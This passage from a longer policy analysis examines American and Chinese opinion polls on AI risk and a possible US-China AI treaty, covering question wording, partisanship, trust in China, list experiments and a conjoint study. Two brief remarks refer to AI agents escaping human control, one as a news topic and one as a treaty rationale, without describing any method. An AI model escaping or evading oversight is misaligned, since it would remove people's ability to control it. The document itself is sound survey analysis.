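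The closest result comes from the Politico poll, which Public First conducted online from 13 to 15 September 2026. The 63% who saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity was made up of 17% who thought it almost certain and 46% who thought the risk large or moderate, according to *民調：大多數美國人認為人工智能毀滅人類的風險真實存在* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Yet only 43% would accept the United States falling behind other countries to make AI safer, while 37% would take the risk to keep the lead. Slightly more, 48%, supported halting work on more advanced systems because today's are advanced enough, while 31% preferred to continue for the sake of the benefits.

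A Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, found a much wider margin. Eight in 10 preferred a careful approach that would manage potential risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The question linked speed to beating China but did not tell respondents that caution might mean losing. Gallup's 2025 question tilted further toward caution by naming a drawback of speed. Only 9% wanted the government to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules for safety and data security, while 80% wanted to keep the rules and 11% were unsure.

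Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in late September 2026, 86% of respondents supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". That wording includes delay as a drawback of caution, but respondents could have assumed that China would be delayed too, or not thought about China.

| Survey | Option for caution | Option for speed | Result |
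|---|---|---|---|
| Politico poll, via Sputnik, September 2026 | Accept falling behind other countries to make AI safer | Accept the risk to keep the American lead | 43% to 37% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage risks | Develop it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
| Gallup, 2025 | Keep rules for safety and data security | Develop AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
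| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Require independent safety standards, even if development slows | Oppose the requirement | 86% to 9% |

Change Research, a polling firm, surveyed 2,702 registered voters from 3 to 7 April 2026. Swartz (2026) reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority chose stricter rules even if the country might give up its lead to China. More Republicans supported this position than opposed it. The result may differ from Politico's because Swartz describes the loss with the word "potentially", and voters may accept a risk of losing the lead more readily than a certain loss. The respondents also differed, and Change Research made them choose a side, whereas a fifth of Politico's respondents chose neither.

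A reminder about China can change answers within a single interview. America's New Majority Project (2024), a conservative polling project, asked voters whether they preferred policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible or policies that limited its development. It then raised the prospect of China becoming the world leader in AI and asked again. Support for the fastest development rose 14 points, from 19% to 33%, while half of the voters still preferred limits. The survey gave voters no counterargument, whereas in a ratification debate, opponents of a treaty would repeat the point for months and supporters would answer it.

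### Wanting to slow down and to stay ahead

In most polls, Americans do not have to choose between slowing AI development and staying ahead of China, and many want both. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a CBS News and YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September 2026. Americans wanted companies to slow AI development but not stop it, and also wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China. Quinnipiac's respondents went a little further, with 30% wanting companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety and another 47% wanting them to slow down. In March 2025, Change Research surveyed 2,299 voters and found majority support both for stricter rules at some cost to American competitiveness and for keeping the lead and slowing China's progress.

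The share of Americans who think it important to lead in AI depends on whether "somewhat important" answers are counted, so advocates of a treaty can accurately cite a much lower figure than opponents. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center, which does not campaign on the issue, surveyed 3,488 adults. Its *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43% considered it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in AI development, and 34% somewhat important. The total of 77% is close to the 79% in Gallup's survey who thought it important for the country to have more advanced AI than others. A survey of 2,000 people by the research organisation RAND also found strong support for American leadership, which *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* calls a "resounding yes".

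Americans generally rate AI safety as more important than competing with China when asked about each separately. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, the Los Angeles Times reported. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

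An advocate would answer that a treaty binding both countries suits people who hold both aims, but those people would have to believe that China was slowing down. The argument is also weaker for respondents who want the United States to go faster than China. Equal limits might let China catch up, and China would have little reason to sign an agreement that kept it behind.

Americans are also unsure which country is ahead in AI. In Pew's survey, 36% thought China was more advanced, 12% thought the United States was, 18% considered them about equal and 33% did not know. American models in fact lead. A voter who thinks China is ahead might welcome a treaty as a way to hold it back, or might reject one that seems to lock in a Chinese advantage. Either way, that voter would have quite a mistaken idea of the proposed treaty, and opinion could change once people learned from public debate which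 country was ahead.

### Party, age and the sponsor's choice of question

Democrats worry more about AI than Republicans do. In the Associated Press-NORC poll, about three quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a similar gap in a September poll for The Economist, where 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks very serious. Republicans care more about American leadership in AI, which 54% of them told Pew was extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats.

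The parties are much closer on safety rules. Gallup found that 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans favoured keeping rules for safety and data security. They differ more over China, and Republicans also differ among themselves. In a Chicago Council on Global Affairs survey conducted from 10 to 21 July 2026, 57% of Americans wanted friendly cooperation and engagement with China, and 40% wanted to limit the growth of its power (Kafura 2026, *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing*). Among Republicans who identified with Trump's Make America Great Again (MAGA) movement, 63% chose limits, while 57% of other Republicans chose cooperation.

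MAGA supporters made up 61% of the Republicans in that survey, so a little over half of all Republicans must have favoured limiting China's power. Yet about three quarters of Republicans gave the cooperative answers in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's poll two months later. Opinion could hardly have changed that much over a summer, so many Republicans probably oppose cooperation with China in general but accept it against a catastrophe that would hit both countries. This is encouraging for a treaty campaign, but opponents would try to present the treaty as a question about China instead of about catastrophe, and the campaign could fail if they succeeded.

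Kafura reports that most of Trump's MAGA supporters still preferred to limit China's power in July 2026, even though Trump had moved towards engagement after he met Xi in Beijing in May. If opinion depended only on cues from the president, they should have been the first group to change. Two months is a short time, however, and they may yet follow him.

The Senate's two-thirds rule makes Republican opinion especially important, but national samples are too small to measure opinion state by state. The Program for Public Consultation separated out the quarter of its respondents who lived in the most Republican states and found that 71% of them supported the autonomous weapons treaty, compared with 76% in the most Democratic states. If support for an AI treaty were spread as evenly, geography would be a smaller obstacle to ratification than usual. The Politico, Pew and Chicago Council results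 suggest that support would be less even for a treaty with China.

Age divides Americans in a similar way. In Pew's survey, 56% of people aged 65 and over called American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, younger people were also more concerned about AI than people over 60. This suggests that younger people are more likely to support an agreement, but older Americans vote more regularly.

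Sponsors influence polls more through their choice of questions than through dishonest numbers. The AI Policy Institute, which supports regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, a proposal with no visible drawback. When the survey asked about government testing of new models, it told respondents that the tests would look for help with cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. Almost anyone would want such tests after hearing that. But Quinnipiac, a university that doesn't campaign on the issue, found equally high support for independent standards, so the majority for some kind of safety regulation is real.

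American Compass, a conservative think tank, has the opposite interest regarding China because it wants tighter controls on chip exports. It polled 1,000 Americans with YouGov in early May 2026. Its summary in *Disfavored Nation* (2026) begins with the finding that Americans see China as a rival or adversary. But in the same poll, 59% considered the opening of trade between the two countries mostly positive, as did 82% of Generation Z. A group that favours engagement could have led with that result if it had paid for the survey.

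### Trust in China, and in those who would enforce a deal

Americans may stop supporting an agreement if they suspect that China will cheat. In a 2024 survey by America's New Majority Project, only 4% of Americans placed a great deal of trust in the Chinese Communist Party to comply. Generation Z was the most trusting group, at 16%. That year, Americans' feelings towards China were also the coldest the Chicago Council had recorded, averaging 26 on a scale from 0 to 100. By July 2026 the average had risen to a still cool 39, with increases among Republicans, Democrats and independents. Trust in Chinese compliance may have recovered somewhat as well, but warmer feelings don't prove it.

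More recent polls measure distrust indirectly. OPB's *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* (2026) reports a May 2026 poll by NPR, the Chicago Council and Ipsos, in which almost 8 in 10 Americans thought China wanted to be the dominant world leader. They saw the threat from China as more economic than military, by 56% to 29%. In YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026), a survey of 1,068 adult citizens later that month, 54% called China unfriendly or an enemy and 22% called it friendly or an ally. Yet more people wanted a closer relationship (35%) than a more distant one (15%).

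YouGov also asked whether American companies should share AI research with Chinese companies. Only 10% thought they should, 53% thought they should not, and 36% were unsure. By comparison, 39% favoured sharing medical research. People treat AI as more sensitive than medicine, which matters for an agreement because inspections would expose some American technology to Chinese inspectors. Inspectors could count chips without learning how a model works, but opponents would be quick to describe any inspection as sharing.

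An American voter who expects Beijing to cheat might reject any treaty, or might accept one with very strict verification. In the earlier example of a scale of inspections, the second voter would raise the American minimum above 60 but remain part of the pro-treaty majority. Researchers cannot distinguish these two voters with a poll that only measures trust in China. They could with a conjoint experiment, which would randomly vary the inspections, limits and penalties in proposed treaties and record which treaties people prefer.

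Someone in the United States would also have to enforce an agreement, and Americans disagree about who should oversee AI. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, respondents divided almost evenly between the technology industry itself (28%), state governments (26%) and Congress (24%). Just 11% chose the president, although only the executive branch can negotiate with China. About one in ten wanted no regulation. Nine months later, Quinnipiac found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, which seems at odds with the industry's narrow lead in the Fox News poll. Respondents to that poll may have chosen whoever seemed to understand the technology, or trust in the industry may have fallen between the two polls.

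Few people in the Associated Press-NORC poll thought either party had an advantage in handling AI, and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it. That disapproval could make it hard for him to persuade voters to support a complicated agreement, though he might find it easier than a Democrat would to reassure Republicans that it was not a surrender.

### How much AI matters to voters

Large majorities put little pressure on a government if the people in them vote on other things. The Argument, an American magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain 2026) reports that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, a quarter of the whole sample, left AI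 off their list.

People who leave a danger off a list of political issues may still care about it. They may doubt that politicians can do anything about it, or have more immediate worries, such as paying the rent. Some respondents may also have called extinction "likely" without firmly believing it. But a member of Congress who looked at these figures would see few votes to win or lose on an AI treaty.

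Other pollsters found what looks like much more intensity. Fox News reported in May 2026 that 40% of registered voters thought it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% thought it very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). In late September, 71% of voters preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails (Quinnipiac University, 2026, *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House*). These results are compatible with Jain's, because a question about AI by name brings it to mind without asking people to weigh it against prices, health care or a war. Someone can sincerely prefer one candidate's position on AI guardrails and still vote for the other candidate because of taxes.

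In the January poll on Russia, 91% of voters wanted a nuclear agreement, but 41% of voters, and 53% of Republicans, said that a candidate's support for one would make no difference to their vote. Support for AI guardrails could well be as shallow, at least among voters who have not yet been affected by AI.

AI may also have become more important to voters between June and the midterm elections in November. Warnings about AI agents escaping control dominated the news in September, and Quinnipiac then found 73% of adults concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But all of these polls predate the vote, and people's stated preference for one kind of candidate does not show that AI changed how anyone voted. Showing that would require evidence from the same voters before and after the election, or a comparison of similar candidates who took different positions on AI.

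When AI came up in the campaigns, it was often because of data centres, which the Los Angeles Times reported had a prominent role in major races. Nearly three quarters of voters opposed having one in their own community, according to *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026), a report on the Quinnipiac results by the public radio station WSHU. Opposition reached 85% among Democrats and about 76% among independents, and Republicans were also opposed, by 55% to 39%. The pollster Tim Malloy attributed the opposition to immediate worries about the environment, noise and energy use. Leaders in Connecticut and New York had either approved moratoriums or spoken out against new centres.

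The Seismic Foundation, which works on public awareness of AI, argues that nearby harms like these mobilise people more than the risk of extinction does. The polls fit that argument. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of adults worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so. In the Associated Press-NORC poll, protecting workers ranked about as high as human control. One respondent to that poll, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, put job losses first, including his own, and pictured self-driving trucks on the interstate all day. He also mentioned the film *Terminator*, but thought he could do nothing about that scenario.

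Campaigners could try to build support for a treaty on such concerns, since voters who already distrust AI companies might welcome limits on them. But politicians can respond to voters' complaints about local harms without any help from China. A governor can block a data centre, and Congress can protect truck drivers. A deal with Beijing is needed only to address the fear of losing control of AI, or of a race that neither country can leave on its own, and in mid-2026 hardly any voters ranked that fear first.

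## What is known of Chinese opinion, and how far the surveys can be trusted

Researchers know far less about Chinese opinion on an AI agreement than about American opinion, mainly because few have asked. Most surveys in China measure enthusiasm for AI by asking whether people use it, trust it or expect it to improve their lives. The two that come closest to covering limits on AI date from 2024 or earlier, and neither described a treaty to respondents.

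The largest recent survey had no questions about losing control of AI, restricting it or cooperating with other countries. *Chinese Citizens' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 15,149 responses to the ten AI questions in a 2024 national survey on scientific literacy. Those questions covered such things as how well people understood AI, how often they used it and whether they expected it to take their jobs.

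International polls sometimes leave out China. In 2026 the British firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and GZERO Media (2026) reports that just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. The firm did not conduct the poll in China, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China's AI models lead the global race but lack in trust*. CGTN (2026), the international channel of China's state broadcaster, announced that 83% of respondents to the broadcaster's poll on AI governance that July wanted more developing countries to help write the rules. Beijing takes the same position, but the respondents were internet users around the world, so the figure does not show what Chinese people think.

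### Two surveys that asked about limits

In April 2024, Corvino and Li surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, the two most prestigious in China (*Survey*, 2024). Many of them will have influence one day, but they are not typical of the country.

About 61% disagreed with the statement that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, while 26% agreed. This is the closest thing to evidence of Chinese support for an agreement, but it is weak. The statement was about what safety requires, so a student who expected AI to be dangerous whatever the two governments did would also have disagreed. Others may have been thinking of cooperation on research or common technical standards, which would restrict nobody.

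The students were less keen on an actual limit. More of them opposed a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems (43%) than supported one (35%). Yet 85% wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI. Fear of extinction probably wasn't the reason, since they ranked AI last among possible causes of extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. Only 17% thought AI could threaten the human race, and 80% expected it to do more good than harm. The AI risk they most often ranked first was surveillance or loss of privacy, which a government could regulate without slowing development.

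Corvino and Li also report an earlier survey by the Center for Long-Term AI, a Beijing research organisation run by the scientist Zeng Yi. 27.4% of Chinese respondents supported a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Another 5.65% supported a six-month pause in all research on large models. In total, about a third supported a pause, close to the level among the students. But 90.8% agreed that every large model used in social services should have to follow a framework for ethics, safety and governance.

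In both surveys, a large majority wanted rules and only a minority wanted to stop AI development. A campaigner could cite the 85% or the 91% as support for "AI safety", but a treaty that capped training would be much closer to the pause that most respondents did not support. The results are also old. Companies have long since built models more capable than GPT-4, and the respondents had not seen the AI agents of 2026 or the warnings about them, so opinion may have moved in either direction.

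### Optimism with worry mixed in

Newer surveys have found very high enthusiasm for AI. In 2025 the communications firm Edelman found that 87% of Chinese respondents trusted AI and that more than seven in ten expected it to help solve problems such as climate change and mental illness, according to *Trust in AI far higher in China than West, poll shows* (2025). In early 2026 the polling company Ipsos found that 83% were excited about AI products and services, according to a summary of a CNN report in the Slovenian article *Zakaj Kitajsko manj skrbi distopija umetne inteligence kot ZDA?*

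Surveys differ on how favorably Chinese people view AI. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the share of Chinese respondents who saw AI as more beneficial than harmful above 85%, according to an essay in the magazine Asterisk. A survey by the accounting firm KPMG found that 69% thought its benefits outweighed its risks, according to *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026). Both are large majorities, but a gap of more than 16 points on such similar questions is a reason not to rely on either number alone.

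When Tang, Wang and colleagues let respondents say they felt both hope and worry about the spread of AI in daily life, 48.4% did so, and only 31.6% were clearly hopeful. Many of the people whom other pollsters count as optimists may therefore also be worried.

Jobs are the most common worry in the surveys. More than four in ten of Tang and colleagues' respondents expected AI to replace their current or intended occupation, rising to 56.5% among people in their sixties. In a separate survey reported by S&P Global (2026), 55% of Chinese respondents aged 55 and over agreed that AI might lead to job losses. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* cites two more surveys. In the first, conducted in 2025 by the research institute of Tencent, a Chinese technology company, nearly 80% of more than 3,000 internet users feared that AI would devalue their professional skills. In the second,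 by People's Daily, 71.59% of young respondents worried about "high-quality employment and the impact of AI technology". That wording combines two concerns, and in a weak labour market many would have chosen it because of employment alone.

People who fear for their jobs won't necessarily support a treaty. A worker who expects to lose a job to Chinese software gains nothing from an agreement on frontier training, and may instead want retraining or stronger protection against dismissal. Data centres, which brought AI into American election campaigns, cause little anger in China. ChinaTalk quotes a student who did fieldwork in Guizhou, a province with many data centres, and found people mostly indifferent to them. Chinese homeowners also have weaker property rights than American ones, so they have fewer ways to fight a data centre they dislike.

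### Attitudes to the United States

A treaty would also depend on what Chinese people think of the United States. *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, by Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, reports a telephone survey of 1,002 adults between 25 April and 16 June 2025, for the Chicago Council and the Carter Center, an American non-profit. Only 17% called the United States a friend of China. When asked about policy, 61% said China should pursue friendly cooperation with the United States when appropriate and limit American power when appropriate. That answer fits almost any policy, including a treaty or a refusal to negotiate one. Another 23% preferred mainly cooperation and 15% mainly limits.

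These attitudes shifted during the survey, after the two governments announced a truce in their trade war on 12 May. The share of respondents who considered the United States a friend rose from 13% before the announcement to 20% after it, and the share who wanted mainly friendly cooperation rose from 18% to 28%. The size of the change is uncertain because the survey was small and different people were interviewed before and after. Still, it suggests that hostility to the United States would not be a fixed obstacle, and that opinion in China may become friendlier because the government has made a deal. The campaigners' argument depends on the opposite, that public opinion leads governments to make a deal.

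Later results showed less friendly attitudes toward the United States. The Carter Center and Emory University surveyed 2,506 adults from October 2025 to January 2026, and 73% saw the United States as a threat to China's national security. According to the Carter Center's *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade*, 57% expected the two countries to reach a balanced trade agreement, 29% expected Washington to make great concessions, and 5% expected Beijing to make them. If a new trade war broke out, 62% wanted their government to retaliate even at a cost to China's economy.

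In one question, respondents chose the best response to American restrictions on advanced chips, which a treaty limiting AI training would have to count. Forty percent chose restrictions on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need and whose supply China dominates; 35% chose more investment in Chinese chips; 21% chose evading the restrictions through other countries; and 4% chose negotiation. Respondents could choose only one answer, so many of the other 96% might also accept talks. But people who want equal treatment and regard Washington as a threat seem unlikely to welcome a treaty that preserves an American lead, or one that lets American inspectors into Chinese data centres without giving Chinese inspectors the same access.

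### Who answers, and what pollsters may ask

Surveys that recruit online or from commercial panels tend to reach too many educated city dwellers. Tang and colleagues' data show roughly how much this matters, because they combine 10,015 online responses with 5,134 home interviews and are weighted to match the population. Among people with a bachelor's degree or more, 82.4% agreed that AI should become part of work and life, compared with 70.2% of those with primary schooling or less. A sample of graduates would therefore exaggerate enthusiasm, though a representative sample would also show a majority in agreement. It would also understate the share of people who fear losing work, which was 34.1% among graduates and 47.0% in the least educated group.

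The differences between city and countryside are more surprising.

| Share of respondents | Urban | Rural |
|---|---|---|
| Know nothing about AI | 8.3% | 22.0% |
| Use AI products often or always | 21.8% | 18.2% |
| Are very confident in China's development of AI | 44.0% | 50.8% |
| Expect AI to replace their occupation | 38.1% | 48.7% |

Rural residents know less about AI than urban residents and fear more for their jobs, yet they are more confident in China's progress. Tang and colleagues attribute this confidence to trust in the state's technology strategy. If they are right, a survey that counts it as optimism about AI is partly measuring people's opinion of the country.

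The choice of questions also limits what the surveys can show. Rules that China issued in 2004 require foreign organisations to work through licensed Chinese firms and to obtain official approval for surveys on social questions. Pollsters who want approval for future surveys therefore have reason to leave out sensitive questions. Other questions are missing for commercial reasons. Worldwide, companies that pay for surveys on AI often want to know whether people will buy it, and have little interest in whether people would accept a cap on training.

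Politically awkward findings do sometimes appear. *The increasing use of artificial intelligence is stoking privacy concerns in China* (Soo, 2018) reports a survey of 8,000 people by the state broadcaster and Tencent's research institute, in which 76.3% saw some forms of AI as a threat to their privacy. The students who ranked surveillance as their top AI worry in 2024 also raised a sensitive subject. But neither survey required respondents to say whether they were worried about the state or companies watching them.

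### Hidden opinions

Even a well-designed question is of little use if people do not answer it honestly. Political scientists call it preference falsification when people state, in public or to an interviewer, an opinion they do not hold. The students answered Corvino and Li's questions anonymously but had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid, and people who answer a telephone survey know that the caller has their number. Kafura and colleagues acknowledge the risk of self-censorship and point out that other organisations found similar patterns. That is reassuring about sampling errors, but the surveys would also agree on a wrong result if people concealed the same opinion from every interviewer.

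A list experiment is one way round this. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many people want their government to slow AI development. She divides 1,000 people at random into two groups of 500. The first group reads three harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and each person reports only how many are true, not which ones. The second group reads the same three plus a fourth, "I want the government to slow AI development." If the first group's average is 1.6 and the second's is 2.0, the fourth statement must account for the extra 0.4, so about 40% of people agree with it. If only 25% agree when she asks directly, some 15% of the population is hiding the opinion.

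The method protects people's privacy unless all four statements are true for them, in which case answering "four" reveals this. It is also imprecise. With 1,000 people and a typical spread of answers, the estimate of 40% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, compared with 3 for a direct question.

Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, found that more than 90% of respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50% to 70% did in list experiments. They regard even those lower figures as an upper limit, because some people may not trust the list either, and conclude that scholars should stop using direct questions to measure political opinion in China. Robinson and Tannenberg (2019), in *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states*, ran four list experiments in an online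 survey in China. Support for the regime appeared 24.5 to 26.5 percentage points higher when respondents were asked directly. The gap was widest among wealthy, urban, female and younger respondents, and online surveys reach some of these groups most easily.

Other scholars were less concerned about the surveys. Wenfang Tang also used a list experiment in *Populist Authoritarianism* (2016) and concluded that most support for the central government was sincere. In *Who Is Afraid of the Chinese State?* (2018), Stockmann, Esarey and Zhang accepted that people overstate their trust in the government but doubted that fear was the reason. People may praise the government to a stranger out of politeness or patriotism, just as people elsewhere exaggerate how often they vote.

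Carelessness could also explain part of the gap. People who pick a number at random will average 1.5 on a list of three statements and 2.0 on a list of four, so the experiment counts half of them as supporters whatever they think. If true support were 90% and a fifth of respondents answered at random, the list experiment would show 82%. To bring the figure down to 70%, half of respondents would have to answer at random. Some concealment therefore seems likely, but the amount is hard to establish.

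All these experiments concerned the Party or the government, so subtracting 25 points from every Chinese figure on AI would be a mistake. How much people conceal probably depends on how far an honest answer would depart from official policy. Fear of losing control of AI now fits that policy. The official 2025 framework lists it as a risk, and in July 2026 Xi Jinping called for AI to stay under human control, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). Even in 2024 the students had little to fear from admitting such a worry, since their government had signed an international declaration on AI risks the year before. The figure of 17% who saw a threat to humanity may therefore be close to the true share.

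Respondents have more reason to hide support for a slowdown, because Chinese policy treats AI as an engine of growth. The true share of students who favoured a pause may therefore be higher than the reported 35%. Support for regulation and for cooperation with the United States could be overstated, since both answers matched the government's preferences, as Corvino and Li acknowledge. If both errors occurred, the survey would mislead campaigners into thinking that the public wanted talks with the United States but not the pause those talks were meant to achieve.

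### Confidence in the state, or no open debate

Commentators give two main explanations for Chinese optimism about AI. The first is that people expect the state to step in if AI goes wrong. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, takes this view in the CNN report. So does a 22-year-old business student in Beijing, who calls the government fully capable of managing the risks. In an Edelman survey, 86% of Chinese respondents trusted their government to do what is right. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and arresting those responsible. It adds that warnings of doomsday strike many Chinese people as remote and Western. The second explanation, a more flattering one, comes from the state news agency Xinhua. Its *Why do Chinese take a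 more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) credits everyday benefits, stronger legal safeguards and a society used to rapid change.

List experiments cast doubt on figures like the 86%. But even at the low end of Carter, Carter and Schick's range, half the population supports the Party, so real confidence must be common. That confidence may be misplaced, because a government can disconnect a dangerous system in its own country but not one that has escaped from a laboratory in California. Someone who trusts Beijing completely could still want a treaty for that reason, but no pollster seems to have asked Chinese respondents about it.

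Wang, a human rights researcher, argues instead that AI faces little visible opposition because the state controls the debate. Censors have removed articles that urged the government to allow foreign AI tools or warned that AI would lower the quality of creative work. When the Tsinghua law professor Lao Dongyan criticised mass surveillance and a plan for a national internet ID, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. New Savanna (2026), a blog, quotes a New York Times report that posts about crashes involving self-driving cars had disappeared and that state media had compared taxi drivers' fears for their jobs to the Luddites, the English workers who smashed machines. Beijing has also broken up the independent groups that might have turned private complaints into a campaign. In the United States, by contrast, unions, parents and environmental groups press their own objections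 to AI.

Wang concedes that people can complain about fraud and lost jobs, particularly if they frame their complaints as a matter of responsible government. This fits the surveys, in which many people admit to such worries. The argument explains the lack of protest better than it explains the optimism, because few respondents tick "more harm than good" even in anonymous surveys, where they are free to do so. But censorship also limits what people hear before they form a view, so their opinions may differ from those they would have formed in an open debate. A list experiment would not detect that effect, because it can only recover opinions that people already hold.

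The essay in Asterisk suggests a third explanation, that enthusiasm is partly fear. In the late 1990s China closed or restructured much of its state industry, and more than 24 million workers had lost their jobs by the end of 1999. According to the essay, people learned that the state would not rescue those who failed to adapt. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the result a "last bus" mentality, in which each new opportunity looks like the last. More than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses in 2023. In 2026 thousands queued outside technology companies to have an AI agent called OpenClaw installed, although the state had warned several times about its security.

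Someone in that queue might tell a pollster that AI is beneficial and mean that it is too important to miss. In one survey that Asterisk cites, 95% of respondents were willing to accept AI and 49% believed it would replace jobs. The OpenClaw craze also suggests that Chinese people don't simply adopt the government's attitude to AI, since they ignored its advice when they thought their own prospects were at stake. People worried about their prospects might resist a slowdown that only China observed but could welcome one that applied to everybody, because nobody could then get ahead of them by continuing.

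## Studies that asked Americans and Chinese the same questions

American and Chinese polls are hard to compare because they rarely use the same questions. A few researchers have asked both publics identical questions, though translation, differences in how people answer questions and concealed opinions can still distort the comparison. Their results are less encouraging for a treaty campaign than the separate polls. Both publics want AI regulated, but Americans care much more than Chinese do about making it safe. Neither public prefers international rules to national ones, and each trusts the other's government least.

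### National or international rules

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports the most detailed comparison, a conjoint experiment run in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in seven countries, including 2,036 in China and 2,012 in the United States. Participants first rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether AI requires regulation. The average was 5.59 in China and 5.40 in the United States, two of the three highest among the seven countries.

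Respondents then compared two proposals for regulating AI, chose one and rated both. They did this nine times, three times each for AI in the workplace, in policing and in war. The proposals varied at random in their purpose (protecting people from AI harms or promoting innovation), their authors (governments or technology firms) and their level (national or international). The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance that people would choose a proposal.

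| Feature of the proposal | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| International instead of national rules | −4.0 | +0.4 |
| Safety instead of innovation | +1.3 | +16.8 |
| Governments instead of technology firms | +10.5 | +2.8 |

The American figure for international rules and the Chinese figure for safety are too small to distinguish from zero. In the other five countries, international rules made a proposal more popular, with increases ranging from 3.4 points in Britain to 7.0 in South Africa. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with trade and environmental politics, where people's preferences reflect their country's competitive position. Americans were also fairly evenly divided in *AI Governance*, a poll by the AI policy group Fathom, in which 49% wanted international coordination on artificial general intelligence and 41% wanted the United States to keep full control.

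The Chinese preference for national rules is real but weak. When one proposal was national and the other international, Chinese respondents chose the national one an estimated 53 or 54 times in 100. By comparison, Americans chose safety over innovation about 65 times in 100. Opinions on whether rules should be national or international also seem unsettled. Across all seven countries, the preference for international rules averaged only 2.9 points, and it was 2.8 points stronger in the third area that respondents considered than in the first.

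Respondents in the seven countries together favoured international rules more for military AI than for any other subject. But Chinese respondents strongly preferred national rules for it, and Americans had no clear preference, so it may not be the best subject for an agreement.

### A proposal both might accept

People who prefer national rules can still accept international ones, and a win-set depends on what people would accept. Chinese respondents rated every kind of proposal higher than respondents elsewhere did, although Lundgren and Tallberg attribute this to habits in how people answer surveys.

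The estimates also allow a prediction of how often people would choose any combination of features over a randomly drawn alternative:

*P*(chosen) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × safety + *β*₂ × firms + *β*₃ × international,

where each feature is 1 if the proposal has it and 0 if not. For international safety rules written by governments, this gives 0.566 + 0.013 − 0.040 = 0.539 in China and 0.428 + 0.168 + 0.004 = 0.600 in the United States. Both publics would therefore choose that proposal more than half the time, which is the most encouraging result in the study for advocates of a treaty.

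| Proposal | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| National safety rules, written by governments | 57.9% | 59.6% |
| National innovation rules, written by governments | 56.6% | 42.8% |
| International safety rules, written by governments | 53.9% | 60.0% |
| International innovation rules, written by governments | 52.6% | 43.2% |
| International safety rules, written by firms | 43.4% | 57.2% |

Americans like the international safety proposal because it is about safety, and would like it nearly as much if firms wrote the rules. Chinese respondents like it because governments write the rules, and their support would fall only slightly if its purpose were innovation instead. Negotiators who weakened the safety terms to please Beijing would therefore lose American support and gain little among the Chinese public, which hardly minds those terms.

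The two publics also differ in how much change they want. Of the eight combinations, Americans least like national rules written by firms to promote innovation (40.0%), which Lundgren and Tallberg consider close to current American policy. The second favourite in China, national rules written by the government to promote innovation, resembles how Lundgren and Tallberg describe Beijing's approach. A campaigner can therefore argue more easily in the United States than in China that policy is at odds with public opinion.

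These estimates combine how many people hold a preference with how strongly they hold it, so a score above 50% does not prove that a majority supports a proposal. Suppose 55% of people slightly prefer national rules but usually choose on other grounds, while 45% always choose international rules. The average effect would favour international rules even though most people preferred national ones.

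The experiment also defined international rules as rules agreed by many countries. A Chinese respondent who disliked such rules might welcome a deal between China and the United States as equals, or might dislike it even more. None of the proposals mentioned frontier AI, a limit on training or foreign inspectors.

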